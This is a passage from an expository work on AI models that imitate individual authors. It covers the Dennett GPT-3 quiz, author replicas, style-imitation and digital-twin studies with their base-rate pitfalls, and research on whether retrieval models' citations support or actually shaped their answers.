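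The list of strings also suggests that Dennett's exact words did little to convince anyone. One seven-word match, "figure out what it ought to do", comes from an answer to the robot question that no expert chose. The longest match, at eleven words, refers to *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* as "my new book", though Dennett had published it in 2013.

### The robot question

The question that most often misled the experts was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, what that would take, and whether human beings differ in some important way from a chess-playing machine, to which we ascribe beliefs as a convenient fiction. Here are the five answers in brief.

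| Answer | Written by | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Smart machines have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on them | Dennett | 5 |
| Some robots already do, such as those of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT | Model | 11 |
| The difference is important, but it isn't that the computer has some extra inner representation | Model | 8 |
| It is possible but very difficult, and perhaps nobody is working on it | Model | 1 |
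| You should build one that works out what it ought to do | Model | 0 |

Dennett added that the old-fashioned way of making a robot with beliefs was "still the best: have a baby". Schwitzgebel admired the wit, which the model's blander answers lacked. But only five of the 25 experts identified Dennett's answer, the number expected from random guessing.

They weren't guessing, though, since 19 of them chose one of two answers by the model. The evidence that they preferred the answer about Brooks to Dennett's is weaker. Of the 16 experts who chose one or the other, 11 chose the answer about Brooks and 5 chose Dennett's. If they had decided by tossing coins, a split at least that uneven would have happened about 21% of the time. The stronger finding is that 20 of the 25 experts didn't choose Dennett's answer.

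The answer that eight experts chose looks less impressive on a second reading. It denies that "the computer has some extra wonderful sort of internal representation", but the view Dennett spent his career opposing is that people, not computers, have something extra. The model seems to have produced a familiar argument of Dennett's with people and computers swapped. The researchers had also accidentally left this answer too long, which may have made the experts slightly more likely to choose it.

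As in the pilot, the model's answers also disagree with each other. In one, Brooks's group is already building robots of the relevant kind, and in another the speaker doesn't know of anybody working on the project. Quiz participants saw these answers side by side and only had to pick out Dennett's. Someone consulting the model would have received one of its four answers, with no way to know which.

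### Free will and a book from 2003

Eleven of the 25 experts again favoured an answer from the model on a second question, about whether human beings have free will and what kinds of freedom are worth having. Dennett replied that anyone who asks for reasons and considers whether they are persuasive already has free will. He suggested that you would hate to lose this freedom, and that "we'd have to institutionalize you" if you did.

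The answer they preferred calls the question "huge and complex", says that there are different types of freedom, and gives the example of not being physically constrained. It stops there because it had reached the length limit. Schwitzgebel points out that this is a standard opening for compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, so the choice made sense. However, the answer never says whether human beings have free will, and it commits Dennett to so little that he would have rejected almost none of it. This kind of quiz favours such caution, since a judge looking for mistakes won't find any.

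Another of the model's answers made the definite but false claim that the speaker was working on a book called *Freedom Evolves*, which would appear the following year, and that the first chapter was already on his website. Dennett published *Freedom Evolves* in 2003, so the claim would have been true about twenty years earlier.

No part of this answer appears in the list of strings that the model shared with the corpus, which shows that the model can express out-of-date content in new words. The same answer refers to "what I call the illusion of free will", an odd phrase for a philosopher who thought we have the kind of free will worth wanting. An expert could catch both problems, the first just by checking a publication date, but a student new to Dennett might miss them.

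### Which Dennett did the model match?

The experts thought Dennett would say that robots have beliefs because they had read his books. In the 1970s and 1980s he became well known for the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally. On his view, to have beliefs is just to be something whose behaviour we can predict well in this way. The standard statement of this position is his essay "True Believers", which he regarded as "the flagship expression" of it, according to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary of the position.

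Chess computers meet this standard. You can try to predict one's next move by assuming that it wants to protect its queen and believes a bishop is threatening it, whereas studying its circuits is hopeless. Dennett explicitly included chess machines among the things that have beliefs, and in those years he also liked to mention Brooks's robots. The answer that 11 experts chose could have come from one of his books of that period.

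*DigiDan's "Mistake"* (Schwitzgebel, 2025), whose title uses the group's nickname for the model, returns to this question. It suggests that the experts did not blunder, because the model's answer was arguably truer to Dennett's corpus than Dennett's own answer. By the end of his career Dennett had become much more sceptical about AI and was warning against "counterfeit people", but this later work was only a small part of his writing. The model matched the earlier and much larger part. This is a real case of the problem in the worked example, where an author affirmed a claim 30 times and then denied it five times.

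That account is plausible, but a remark by Dennett complicates it. Soon after the quiz, he told Schwitzgebel he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, saying that he still insisted chess-playing computers are very limited agents, and that we can predict their moves by attributing to them beliefs about the pieces and the rules, and a desire for checkmate. His quiz answer had argued that smart machines don't have beliefs because they are not autonomous agents. The added sentence would have partly withdrawn that reason and brought his answer closer to the one the experts had chosen.

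The disagreement may have arisen because Dennett had changed his mind, in which case the model stated a view he no longer held. Or he may have reduced a more complicated view to a joke, in which case the experts and the model were partly right about what he still believed.

The evidence for a change of mind on this point is weaker than the 2025 post suggests. Tufts University's list of Dennett's work, *Publications*, dates "The Problem with Counterfeit People" to May 2023, more than a year after the fine-tuning, so the model could not have learned from it. The essay is also about a different matter. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, describes it as alarmist and scathing about the leading AI companies, but someone can fear machines that pass for people and still think that a chess program has beliefs. According to a summary by DVIDS, the American military's media service,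 Dennett seems to have urged people in a talk from the same period not to rule out that systems like ChatGPT could reach "real understanding", and then argued that nobody should make counterfeit people. He apparently saw no conflict between the two.

A follow-up question such as "Does a chess computer believe that its queen is in danger?" would have quickly shown which of the two readings was right. Dennett died in April 2024, so we now have only his answer, his regret about it and his books.

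Dennett may have changed his mind. Aaron Zimmerman, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, suggested that he did so by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. Schwitzgebel found this plausible and related it to Dennett's distinction between "Popperian" thinkers, which learn by testing hypotheses, and "Gregorian" ones, which can also build and use tools for thinking. Dennett would presumably have said that GPT-3 was neither. A reader proposed the simpler remedy of giving recent writings more weight in training. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but warned that giving too much weight to too small a corpus can produce strange or unstable results. Dennett wrote enough for it to be worth trying, but most authors have written far less, and only part of that since they last changed their minds.

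### Plausible to experts, acceptable to the author

The Dennett quiz is an indistinguishability test, which measures how well judges can tell an author's answers from a model's. It does not measure fidelity, which depends on whether the author endorses what the model wrote. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

The imaginary models of Clara Voss showed that a model can reproduce an author's style or opinions without reproducing both. The quiz has a further problem. A model that gave only the opinions Dennett held in 1987 might convince experts who knew him from his books of that period, and every mistaken vote would improve its score.

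Using experts is still reasonable. They know Dennett's arguments as well as his style, so they will reject many answers that get his views wrong. The ten questions concerned subjects he had discussed in print for decades, where expert opinion ought to be a good guide. For a dead author we may have nothing better. This defence works as long as the experts' picture of the author matches what the author now thinks. On the robot question, their picture differed at least from what he wrote that day, and a table of scores would not show such a mismatch.

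The researchers could have used a more direct method by asking Dennett to mark each of the 40 model answers as one he accepted, accepted with changes or rejected. He did give Vice a general verdict, saying that most of the answers were "pretty good" but a few were "nonsense or obvious failures" to get his views right. A few of the best said "something I would sign on to without further ado".

This is the closest the experiment comes to evidence of fidelity, and it is more favourable to the model than a sceptic might expect. But we don't know how many of the model's answers Dennett would have endorsed, how many he would have amended, or whether the experts chose the ones he liked. Even an answer he would happily have endorsed counted as a wrong choice in the quiz, because each question had only one correct answer.

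That single correct answer was only a small sample of what Dennett might have said. One commenter, P.D. Magnus, objected that Dennett's reply about robots didn't answer the question, which asked what we could build, not what we have built. Magnus also wondered whether Dennett would have written differently in an ordinary interview, without knowing that his words would appear beside a machine's. Schwitzgebel accepted that this might have influenced him, and remarked to another reader, "Noisiness in the response is not all on the GPT-3 side!" If Dennett had answered the same questions again six months later, the researchers would have had some measure of how closely he agreed with himself, and it would be unfair to expect a model to agree with him more closely than that.

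Schwitzgebel insisted that the experiment was not a Turing test, in which a judge holds a conversation and tries to decide whether the other party is human. The experts read single short answers, and Schwitzgebel had no doubt that they would soon have identified the model if they could have questioned it at length. Follow-up questions also help anyone who wants to know an author's opinion, because they show whether the speaker can defend a position and answer consistently.

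The linguist Emily Bender told Vice she was not surprised that a model trained on Dennett could produce more text that sounds like him. Schwitzgebel and Strasser, who had predicted 80%, were clearly surprised by how well it did. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the 51% result is weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The difference between convincing an expert and satisfying the author doesn't depend on the model's age.

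### Replicas since the experiment

The researchers never opened the Dennett model to the public, whereas anyone can go online and use Peter Singer AI, a chatbot that answers as the Australian moral philosopher. Sankalpa Ghose developed it with Singer's participation. BMJ's *Is that what I think like?* (2025) describes how Ghose gathered Singer's writings, identified priority topics and a character for the bot, and then tested versions with Singer and colleagues. Singer could therefore object to answers while Ghose could still change the system.

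For *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (2025), Matti Häyry, who knows Singer personally, interviewed the chatbot about sentience and ethics and then asked Singer what he thought of its answers, a step the Dennett quiz left out. Häyry found the experience "almost authentic" and the answers close to what Singer might say, except for a tendency to avoid confrontation at some crucial points. Singer said he had the same impression.

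Häyry conducted one interview and reports a general impression rather than judging each answer. Still, the interview revealed a fault that a quiz could easily have missed. Singer is famous for conclusions that many people find outrageous, so a chatbot that backs away from confrontation misrepresents him even if he could have written every sentence it produces. We would expect this fault in a chatbot trained to be agreeable, although the interview can't establish the cause.

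Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma has since built a replica of him, called "e-Schwitz". Sharma discussed it at a conference in Singapore, arguing that such systems have to trade off fidelity to the corpus against novelty. Schwitzgebel, unlike Dennett, can still tell Sharma when the replica gets him wrong. Strasser has turned to what a replica could mean for the person it imitates. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) treats replicas as a possible new kind of legacy, alongside the books, music and art that people leave behind.

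## Later tests of style and opinion

The Dennett quiz tested style and opinion together, because an expert could pick an answer for its prose or for its philosophy. Researchers have since measured the two separately. Given only a short prompt, the chatbots of early 2026 rarely wrote like a particular ordinary person, but further training on an author's work brought a model's style much closer to the author's. Reported accuracies on opinion range from about 70% to 90%, but a model with no information about the person can achieve much of that.

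### Imitating a hundred reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models on imitating Amazon product reviewers. They were concerned with fraud. Someone forging a message from a colleague will probably paste a few samples of the colleague's writing into a chatbot and ask for another, so Gupta and Ishihara used equally simple methods.

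To measure style, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Its developers trained it to produce similar lists for texts by the same writer. The distance between two texts is close to 0 when their lists are nearly proportional, and grows as the lists become less so. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart and two by different people were 0.37 apart. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the same-person pairs from the different-person pairs.

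Gupta and Ishihara then chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles from a pool of 2,144. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. They used one prompt with minimal instructions and a longer one that added guidance on style and told the model not to copy. An imitation passed if its distance from the person's own reviews was below the threshold.

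| Writer of the new review | Passed, simple prompt | Passed, longer prompt | Sentences identical to the person's own (simple, longer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743, 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11, 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38, 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34, 47 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13, 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2, 3 |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying people's own sentences, which are in their style but were written about something else. When Gupta and Ishihara compared half of each person's reviews with the other half, they found only 58 identical sentences across all 100 people. Gemini copied more than ten times as many, even when told not to. It also reused sentences with small changes. One reviewer had regretted not thinking of a brand "before I had bought the Proctor-Silex". Gemini kept the sentence but replaced the brand name with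 "the off-brand torture device".

Unlike the Dennett study, this one included a comparison with the reviewers' own repetition, which also shows a fault in the other models. People reuse favourite phrases, but GPT 5.2 shared fewer phrases with a reviewer than that reviewer's reviews shared with one another, so its low overlap is partly a failure to imitate the reviewer.

Except for Gemini's, the imitations were on average at least as far from the target as a stranger's review. The average distance was 0.38 for Claude Opus and more than 0.43 for the other four models, compared with 0.37 for two different people. Each model seems to have its own style, which three sample reviews do little to change. Gupta and Ishihara trained a simple program to tell the six models and the human reviewers apart by their words, and it was right about 87% of the time. Contractions such as "I've" and "it's" were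 among its most useful clues.

Five of the six models were better at imitating a person whose reviews closely resembled one another. An unusual style made no reliable difference. An author who writes differently for newspapers than for friends may therefore be harder to imitate than one whose style is unusual but consistent.

These results apply to short prompts and to models available in January 2026, and newer models may do better. The reviewers were also unknown to the public, whereas a famous novelist's books and parodies of them are probably in a model's training data. Finally, a program judged the imitations. Readers are easier to fool, as the Dennett experts showed, so an imitation that fails this test could still convince them.

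### Training on one author's work

Gupta and Ishihara left out fine-tuning because a fraudster would rarely take the trouble, though they note that other researchers have found it effective for personalised writing. Someone building a model of an author has good reason to use it. In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model called CharacterBot to learn the opinions as well as the style of Lu Xun, a Chinese writer famous for his critical essays on society and culture.

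They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and trained it further on 638 essays, each in its original form and in a third-person version with phrases such as "Lu Xun points out". The third-person versions were meant to help the model connect each view with the person who held it. The Dennett pilot could lose that connection when it cut books into pieces. The method works only if the rewriting correctly identifies which views are Lu Xun's own.

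Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to turn the essays into three kinds of exercise: multiple-choice questions about his views, open questions with answers, and plain sentences to rewrite in his style. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the results, and two people with literary training also scored some of them.

| Test | CharacterBot | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in Lu Xun's style (0 to 1), AI judge | 0.94 | 0.47 |
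| Rewriting in Lu Xun's style (0 to 1), human judges | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Style of open answers (1 to 5), AI judge | 2.89 | 2.54 |
| Style of open answers (1 to 5), human judges | 3.55 | 3.15 |
| Content of open answers (1 to 5), AI judge | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Content of open answers (1 to 5), human judges | 3.76 | 3.49 |
| Multiple-choice questions about his views | 88% | 73% |

Training improved style far more clearly than opinion. CharacterBot scored twice as high as GPT-4o on rewriting, but for the content of the open answers, the AI judge's scores showed no difference and the human judges' scores showed a modest one. The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Qwen2.5-7B already scored 79% before this training. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so most of the improvement over guessing came from what the model had learned elsewhere or could work out from the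 options.

One question was why literature in China had not changed much. GPT-4o chose the influence of old-school figures, which is plausible. CharacterBot correctly chose the absence of real revolution and progress, the reason Lu Xun gives in the essay. But Wang and colleagues had trained CharacterBot on the full text of the essays. They had also divided the questions at random between training and testing, so it had usually been trained on another question about the same essay. The test therefore shows that CharacterBot learned what Lu Xun wrote, but not that it could predict his view of something he never wrote about.

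A builder who can't fine-tune a model has to decide what to put in the prompt. In *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models*, seven older models continued five recent novels, and literature students compared the best continuations with the real ones. The most successful prompts described the author's vocabulary, sentence patterns and habitual metaphors. Continuations from these prompts averaged 3.4 out of 5 for style and 2.6 for story structure. When the researchers added the author's biography and personality to the prompts, the scores fell to 1.6 and 1.2.

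This is weak evidence, with only five novels and five raters, but it suggests that telling a model who an author is can interfere with showing it how the author writes. It also gives a reason to distrust automatic judges, because an AI judge rated the prompts with only biography and personality highest for style, and the students did not.

### Scoring a prediction of someone's answers

Most of the evidence about predicting an individual's opinions comes from surveys of ordinary people. Researchers give a model information about one person, such as earlier answers or an interview, then ask it new questions and compare its answers with the person's own. Surveys offer fixed options, so a program can score the answers. In this literature, "digital twin" usually means a model that answers survey questions as one particular respondent.

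The simplest measure is accuracy. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) give a twin 1 point for choosing the right category and 0 for choosing a wrong one. For answers on a scale, they give partial credit:

score = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / largest possible difference

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This scoring is generous, because a twin that always answers 4 is never off by more than 3 points and so scores at least 0.5 with everyone.

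Correlation measures whether the twins differ from one another in the same way as the people do. For each question, let hᵢ be the answer of person i and tᵢ the answer of that person's twin, with bars for the averages over everyone:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

The result is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the people's, and about 0 if they do not indicate who answered high or low. Twins that all answer one point too high can still have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation does not guarantee accuracy. If every twin gives the same answer, the formula divides by zero, so Kinzinger and Hartmann count the correlation as 0.

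People also contradict themselves, so some researchers ask each person the same questions again, often two weeks later, and divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and her twin matches 68% of her answers, the twin's normalised accuracy is 0.68/0.80, or 0.85. The correction is fair, but a newspaper reader who sees "85% accurate" may not realise that the twin got almost a third of her answers wrong.

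### Why the commonest answer scores so well

Suppose 80 out of 100 people answer yes to a question. A program that always prints "yes" is right 80% of the time without any information about the individual people. Its "yes" is a base-rate answer, the one most people would give.

Now suppose a model reads everyone's diary first. It correctly predicts no for 12 of the 20 people who answer no, but also wrongly predicts no for 12 of the others.

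| | Always "yes" | Diary reader |
|---|---|---|
| Right about people who answer yes | 80 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Right about people who answer no | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.42 |

The two accuracies are identical, although only the diary reader has learned anything about individuals. Dividing by the rate at which people repeat their own answers doesn't separate them. If that rate is 90%, both score 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. We could then truthfully say that the one-word program is 89% as good at giving people's answers as the people themselves.

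In 2025 Toubia and colleagues published Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions in four rounds. The questions included tests of personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and the last round repeated some tasks to measure consistency. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, twins built from these data had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 when normalised.

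Peng and colleagues then used the dataset for a "mega-study" of 19 smaller studies, *Digital twins as funhouse mirrors* (2025), with 164 outcomes. They varied how much the model received about each person. Kinzinger and Hartmann give the results:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model, only random answers | 0.629 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
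| The full set of answers | 0.748 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers improved its accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no information about that person. The improvement over a short list of demographic facts was only 0.002, a difference that chance could easily produce. The correlation between people's answers and those of their digital twins averaged about 0.20. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

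The problem persists in newer models. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used the same dataset to test six models, including recent ones from DeepSeek and Google. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0% across 17 tasks. Most correlations between people and their digital twins on individual questions were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce.

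Zhang and Ma found much higher correlations within each person, across that person's answers to different questions. These correlations also have a base-rate problem, which makes them weaker evidence for an author model than they seem. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with "I try to be fair" than with "I enjoy cruelty", so a twin with no personal information would get much of the pattern right for almost anyone.

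### When personal information helps

Some twins do learn about individuals. The best-known are the agents that Park and colleagues described in 2024. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and the researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words, into a model's prompt. The agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour.

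Kinzinger and Hartmann report figures from a later version of that work. Normalised accuracy was 0.83 for agents given the interview, 0.86 when survey answers were added, and 0.74 for agents given only demographic information. It was 0.80 on personality tests and 0.66 on economic games, in which people make decisions about money. The interview's gain of 0.09 over demographic information is the most informative result, because the 0.83 alone would make the interview's contribution look much larger.

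Kinzinger and Hartmann found a larger effect with an existing survey, the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed households since 1984. They chose 500 participants and held back their answers to 183 questions. Three open models, from Alibaba, Google and the French company Mistral, received up to 766 of each person's other answers and produced more than 2.1 million predictions. The licence for the survey data ruled out the leading commercial models.

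With no personal information, Alibaba's Qwen 3 had an accuracy of 65 to 66% and a correlation of 0. With all the personal information, it reached 76% and 0.50. The best accuracy for any model was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59. Kinzinger and Hartmann also divided the questions into three groups by how well the model did on them without personal information. Moving from basic demographics to the full set of information raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest group and only 2.2 on the easiest. The extra information helped most where a common answer would have been wrong, which is good evidence that these twins went beyond base rates.

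Kinzinger and Hartmann think personal information helped more here than in the mega-study because their survey covers more of what distinguishes people. Their choice of questions probably also helped. They drew the held-back questions at random from the same survey, so a model given someone's answers about a job, a flat and a move to Germany was then asked more about the same things. Only about 4% of the 183 held-back questions, or roughly seven, concerned attitudes, values or personality. The study is therefore strong evidence that a model can infer facts about a person's life from other facts, but it provides little evidence about opinions.

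Its results on how to present the information are more useful to builders of author models. With all the information included, twins did better when the prompt contained a person's original questions and answers than when it contained a summary. One woman, asked whether she gets annoyed when others take her attention away, chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options. The summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed, which lost the strength of her answer. A summary of a philosopher's position can lose a "probably" or an "in most cases" in the same way. Keeping the original wording made the prompt almost three times as long.

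More information doesn't always help, though. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, the number of answers mattered, and choosing those on which people differed most didn't help. But when Zhang and Ma had twins answer a personality questionnaire, the background answers most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the full set. A builder with limited space should probably choose passages relevant to the question, as retrieval is designed to do.

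### People who differ from the average

Averaging over everyone can hide the errors that matter most for an author model, so *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether predictions also worked for people with unusual personalities.

The study used 125 Facebook users who had taken a personality test and shared at least 25 posts. Four models each read each user's posts and filled in a 60-item questionnaire as that person. The questionnaire gives scores from 1 to 5 on five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models then filled it in again without seeing any posts.

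GPT-4's predictions of openness were off by 0.50 points on average when it had the posts and by 0.58 when it didn't. But two much smaller models, Gemma and Llama, were off by only 0.47 without the posts. Elsewhere, the posts sometimes made predictions much better and sometimes made them worse.

GPT-4's error averaged 0.50 points but differed widely between users. It was about 0.2 points for the quarter with the highest openness scores and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Half of the users scored 4.25 or more for openness, so a model that rates nearly everyone as very open will do well on average while getting the least open people badly wrong.

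Di Cursi and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4 with a score drawn at random from a large population. GPT-4 easily beat the random draw's error of 0.68, but this is a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve and the people tested resemble the population, a random draw misses by about 41% more than guessing the average every time, because the draw adds its own variation to the person's. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the posts is a much more demanding test, because it isolates what the posts contributed.

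Longer texts didn't reliably reduce the errors either. But when the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual trait scores instead of posts, it answered convincingly for people with very high or low extraversion and neuroticism. So GPT-4 could sometimes play an unusual person from a description, and much of its difficulty was in inferring that description from casual posts. GPT-4 is old, and the other models were small. Essays also state opinions far more directly than Facebook posts reveal personality, so an author model starts with better evidence.

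Zhang and Ma found the same pull towards the middle in newer models. Twins tended to answer too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. They were also too well informed and too reasonable. In one task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an arbitrary number, which usually draws their guesses towards it. Twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, 99.95% of the time. Another task asks about a vaccine, which roughly 45% of people typically refuse, apparently because harm from acting feels worse than harm from doing nothing. In five of the models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused it.

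These twins replaced a person's ignorance and caution with the model's knowledge and good sense. If an author model corrects the author's mistakes without telling the reader, the reader may admire a view the author never held.

Adding dates to the prompt did not help much. Zhang and Ma used a second dataset that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic, and told the models when each survey took place and what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised the dates, but their accuracy barely changed. DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, stayed between 76.5% and 77.0%. The models had not trained on dated writing by these people, so dated passages may still help a model learn how an author's views changed. But the result suggests that adding today's date to a prompt is not enough.

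### From survey answers to reasoned views

An author's view is usually a piece of reasoning, which can't be scored like a multiple-choice answer. Zhang and Ma came a little closer to testing such views by asking people and their twins to write freely. In English, twins with detailed personal information matched the content of people's writing more closely than twins with only demographic information, but their style improved much less. People mentioned more specific names and places than the twins did, however much information the twins had. CharacterBot showed the opposite pattern, with a large gain in style and a smaller one in content. Facts in a prompt and training on an author's prose may improve different things.

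*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on reasoning. The researchers collected papers by 217 AI researchers and treated the introductions as records of how each person identifies a problem and decides how to approach it. They grouped each person's papers by topic and kept the most recent topic for testing, so a model had to do more than repeat the person's favourite method to succeed. The model received the earlier papers and had to reason about a new problem as that person would.

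Three senior PhD students rated 100 of GPT-5.1's attempts. They judged that 2% carried over the researcher's way of thinking and 38% were failed attempts to do so. Another 51% only imitated earlier research, and 9% were unrelated to the researcher's way of thinking. When the model received papers on the new topic, the success rate rose only to 4%.

The 2% success rate is very low, but the standard for success was vague. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, and nobody asked the researchers' close colleagues to attempt the same task. If a longtime co-author would succeed 10% of the time, 2% would be a less severe result.

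A check against base rates gives firmer evidence. Gu and colleagues had another AI model rate how closely each attempt matched what the researcher had written, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Papers the model received | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Another researcher's | 3.49 | 3.27 | 3.19 | 2.94 |
| The researcher's own earlier papers | 3.62 | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.13 |

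Gu and colleagues emphasise that a researcher's own papers worked better than someone else's, which shows that it mattered whose papers the models received. But in all four models, the researcher's own papers worked slightly worse than no papers. Someone else's papers seem to have misled the models more than the researcher's own did. GPT-5.1 did improve slightly on separate ratings of consistency with the researcher's habits, for example from 4.16 to 4.26 for how the researcher frames problems. So the earlier papers made its reasoning sound a little more like the researcher's without bringing it closer to what the researcher did next.

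The difference between matching an author's wording and matching their meaning was even clearer after fine-tuning. When Gu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen 3 on many researchers, with a profile to identify each, its wording came closer to the real papers, but the match in meaning fell from 3.41 to 2.99.

The comparison with a model that has no personal information works for authors as it does for surveys. Clara Voss's model will probably say that children should be able to walk to school safely, and she will agree, but so would almost any essayist who writes about cities. To find out what her essays contribute, we can ask the same model the same questions without them, or with the essays of another critic of cars. The useful questions are those on which she and the other critic disagree. The comparison also works for dead authors, if experts can agree on questions that an author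 answered in writing and the builders keep that writing out of the corpus.

Survey researchers compute correlations across hundreds of people on one question, but an author model has only one person to match. We can instead compute the correlation across many questions for one author, though we then have to subtract the pattern of answers that nearly everyone shares. Otherwise the model gets credit for predicting common preferences, such as Voss's preference for fairness over cruelty.

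Fixed options also hide right answers given for the wrong reasons, an error that matters more for an author than for a survey respondent. Suppose a model says that Voss would admit driverless taxis because they cause fewer accidents, when her actual reason is that they needn't park. A survey would mark "admit" as correct, but the model would get her view of taxis that wait at the kerb wrong. On the other hand, an author model can draw on published reasons, which most survey twins lack. The poor correlations in surveys may therefore underestimate how well a model could predict an author who argues carefully and holds to the same principles.

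Dividing the model's accuracy by the person's consistency carries over least well. If someone answers a personality question differently after two weeks, the change is probably noise, but if Voss answers differently about taxis, she may have read a new study and changed her mind. Her consistency score would then fall and the model's normalised accuracy would rise, even though the model had missed the change.

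## Tracing and explaining an answer

A reader can learn from an accuracy score that most of an author model's answers are right, but not whether a particular answer is. To judge a single answer, the reader needs something to inspect, such as a passage the model cites, the training text that shaped the answer, the activity inside the network, or the reasons the model gives.

Suppose someone asks a model of Clara Voss whether a city should let driverless taxis into its centre. It answers, "Keep them out. A driverless taxi is still a car, and cars take the space where people could sit and talk," and cites page 31 of her 1998 essay. The answer is wrong, because Voss would let the taxis in as long as they never park. Her friend knows this, but the reader has only the model and perhaps a copy of the essay.

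Researchers developed most available methods to explain why a model produced a piece of text, but the reader wants to know whether Voss holds the view in that text. A method can therefore explain the model well and still give the reader little help in judging the answer.

### Following a citation to the page

With retrieval, the software numbers the passages it gives the model, and the model ends each sentence with the number of a passage. The reader can then compare the sentence with the passage. For example, Voss wrote on page 31 that *parked* cars take the space where people could sit and talk. The model left out "parked", and with it her reason for making an exception for taxis that keep moving. A reader who checks the page can find this omission in a minute.

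Errors of this kind are common. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations on 130 research questions. A program checked whether each cited link worked. Another language model then judged whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence that cited it, and whether it supported the specific facts in that sentence. These are the results for six of the models.

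| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Nearly all the cited pages exist and look relevant, so a reader who only glances at them may conclude that the report is sound. The newest models were not the best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% for support, well below Opus 4.5.

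More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. If so, giving an author model everything Voss wrote may produce worse citations than giving it a few well-chosen passages.

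The scoring was strict. The program treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, and a claim counted as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. Other tests produced different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across search engines and research systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results on another benchmark from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. All these systems searched the open web. A library of one author's books should be easier to cite accurately, but a builder would have to test that.

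A citation can pass this check even if the cited passage had no influence on the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the sentence that cites it, and faithful if the model relied on the passage. A model that can already answer from its training may write the answer and then attach whichever passage fits, which they call post-rationalization.

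Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that adding a few words to a passage can change which source a model cites. They gave a small model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer onto the end of another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the five passages.

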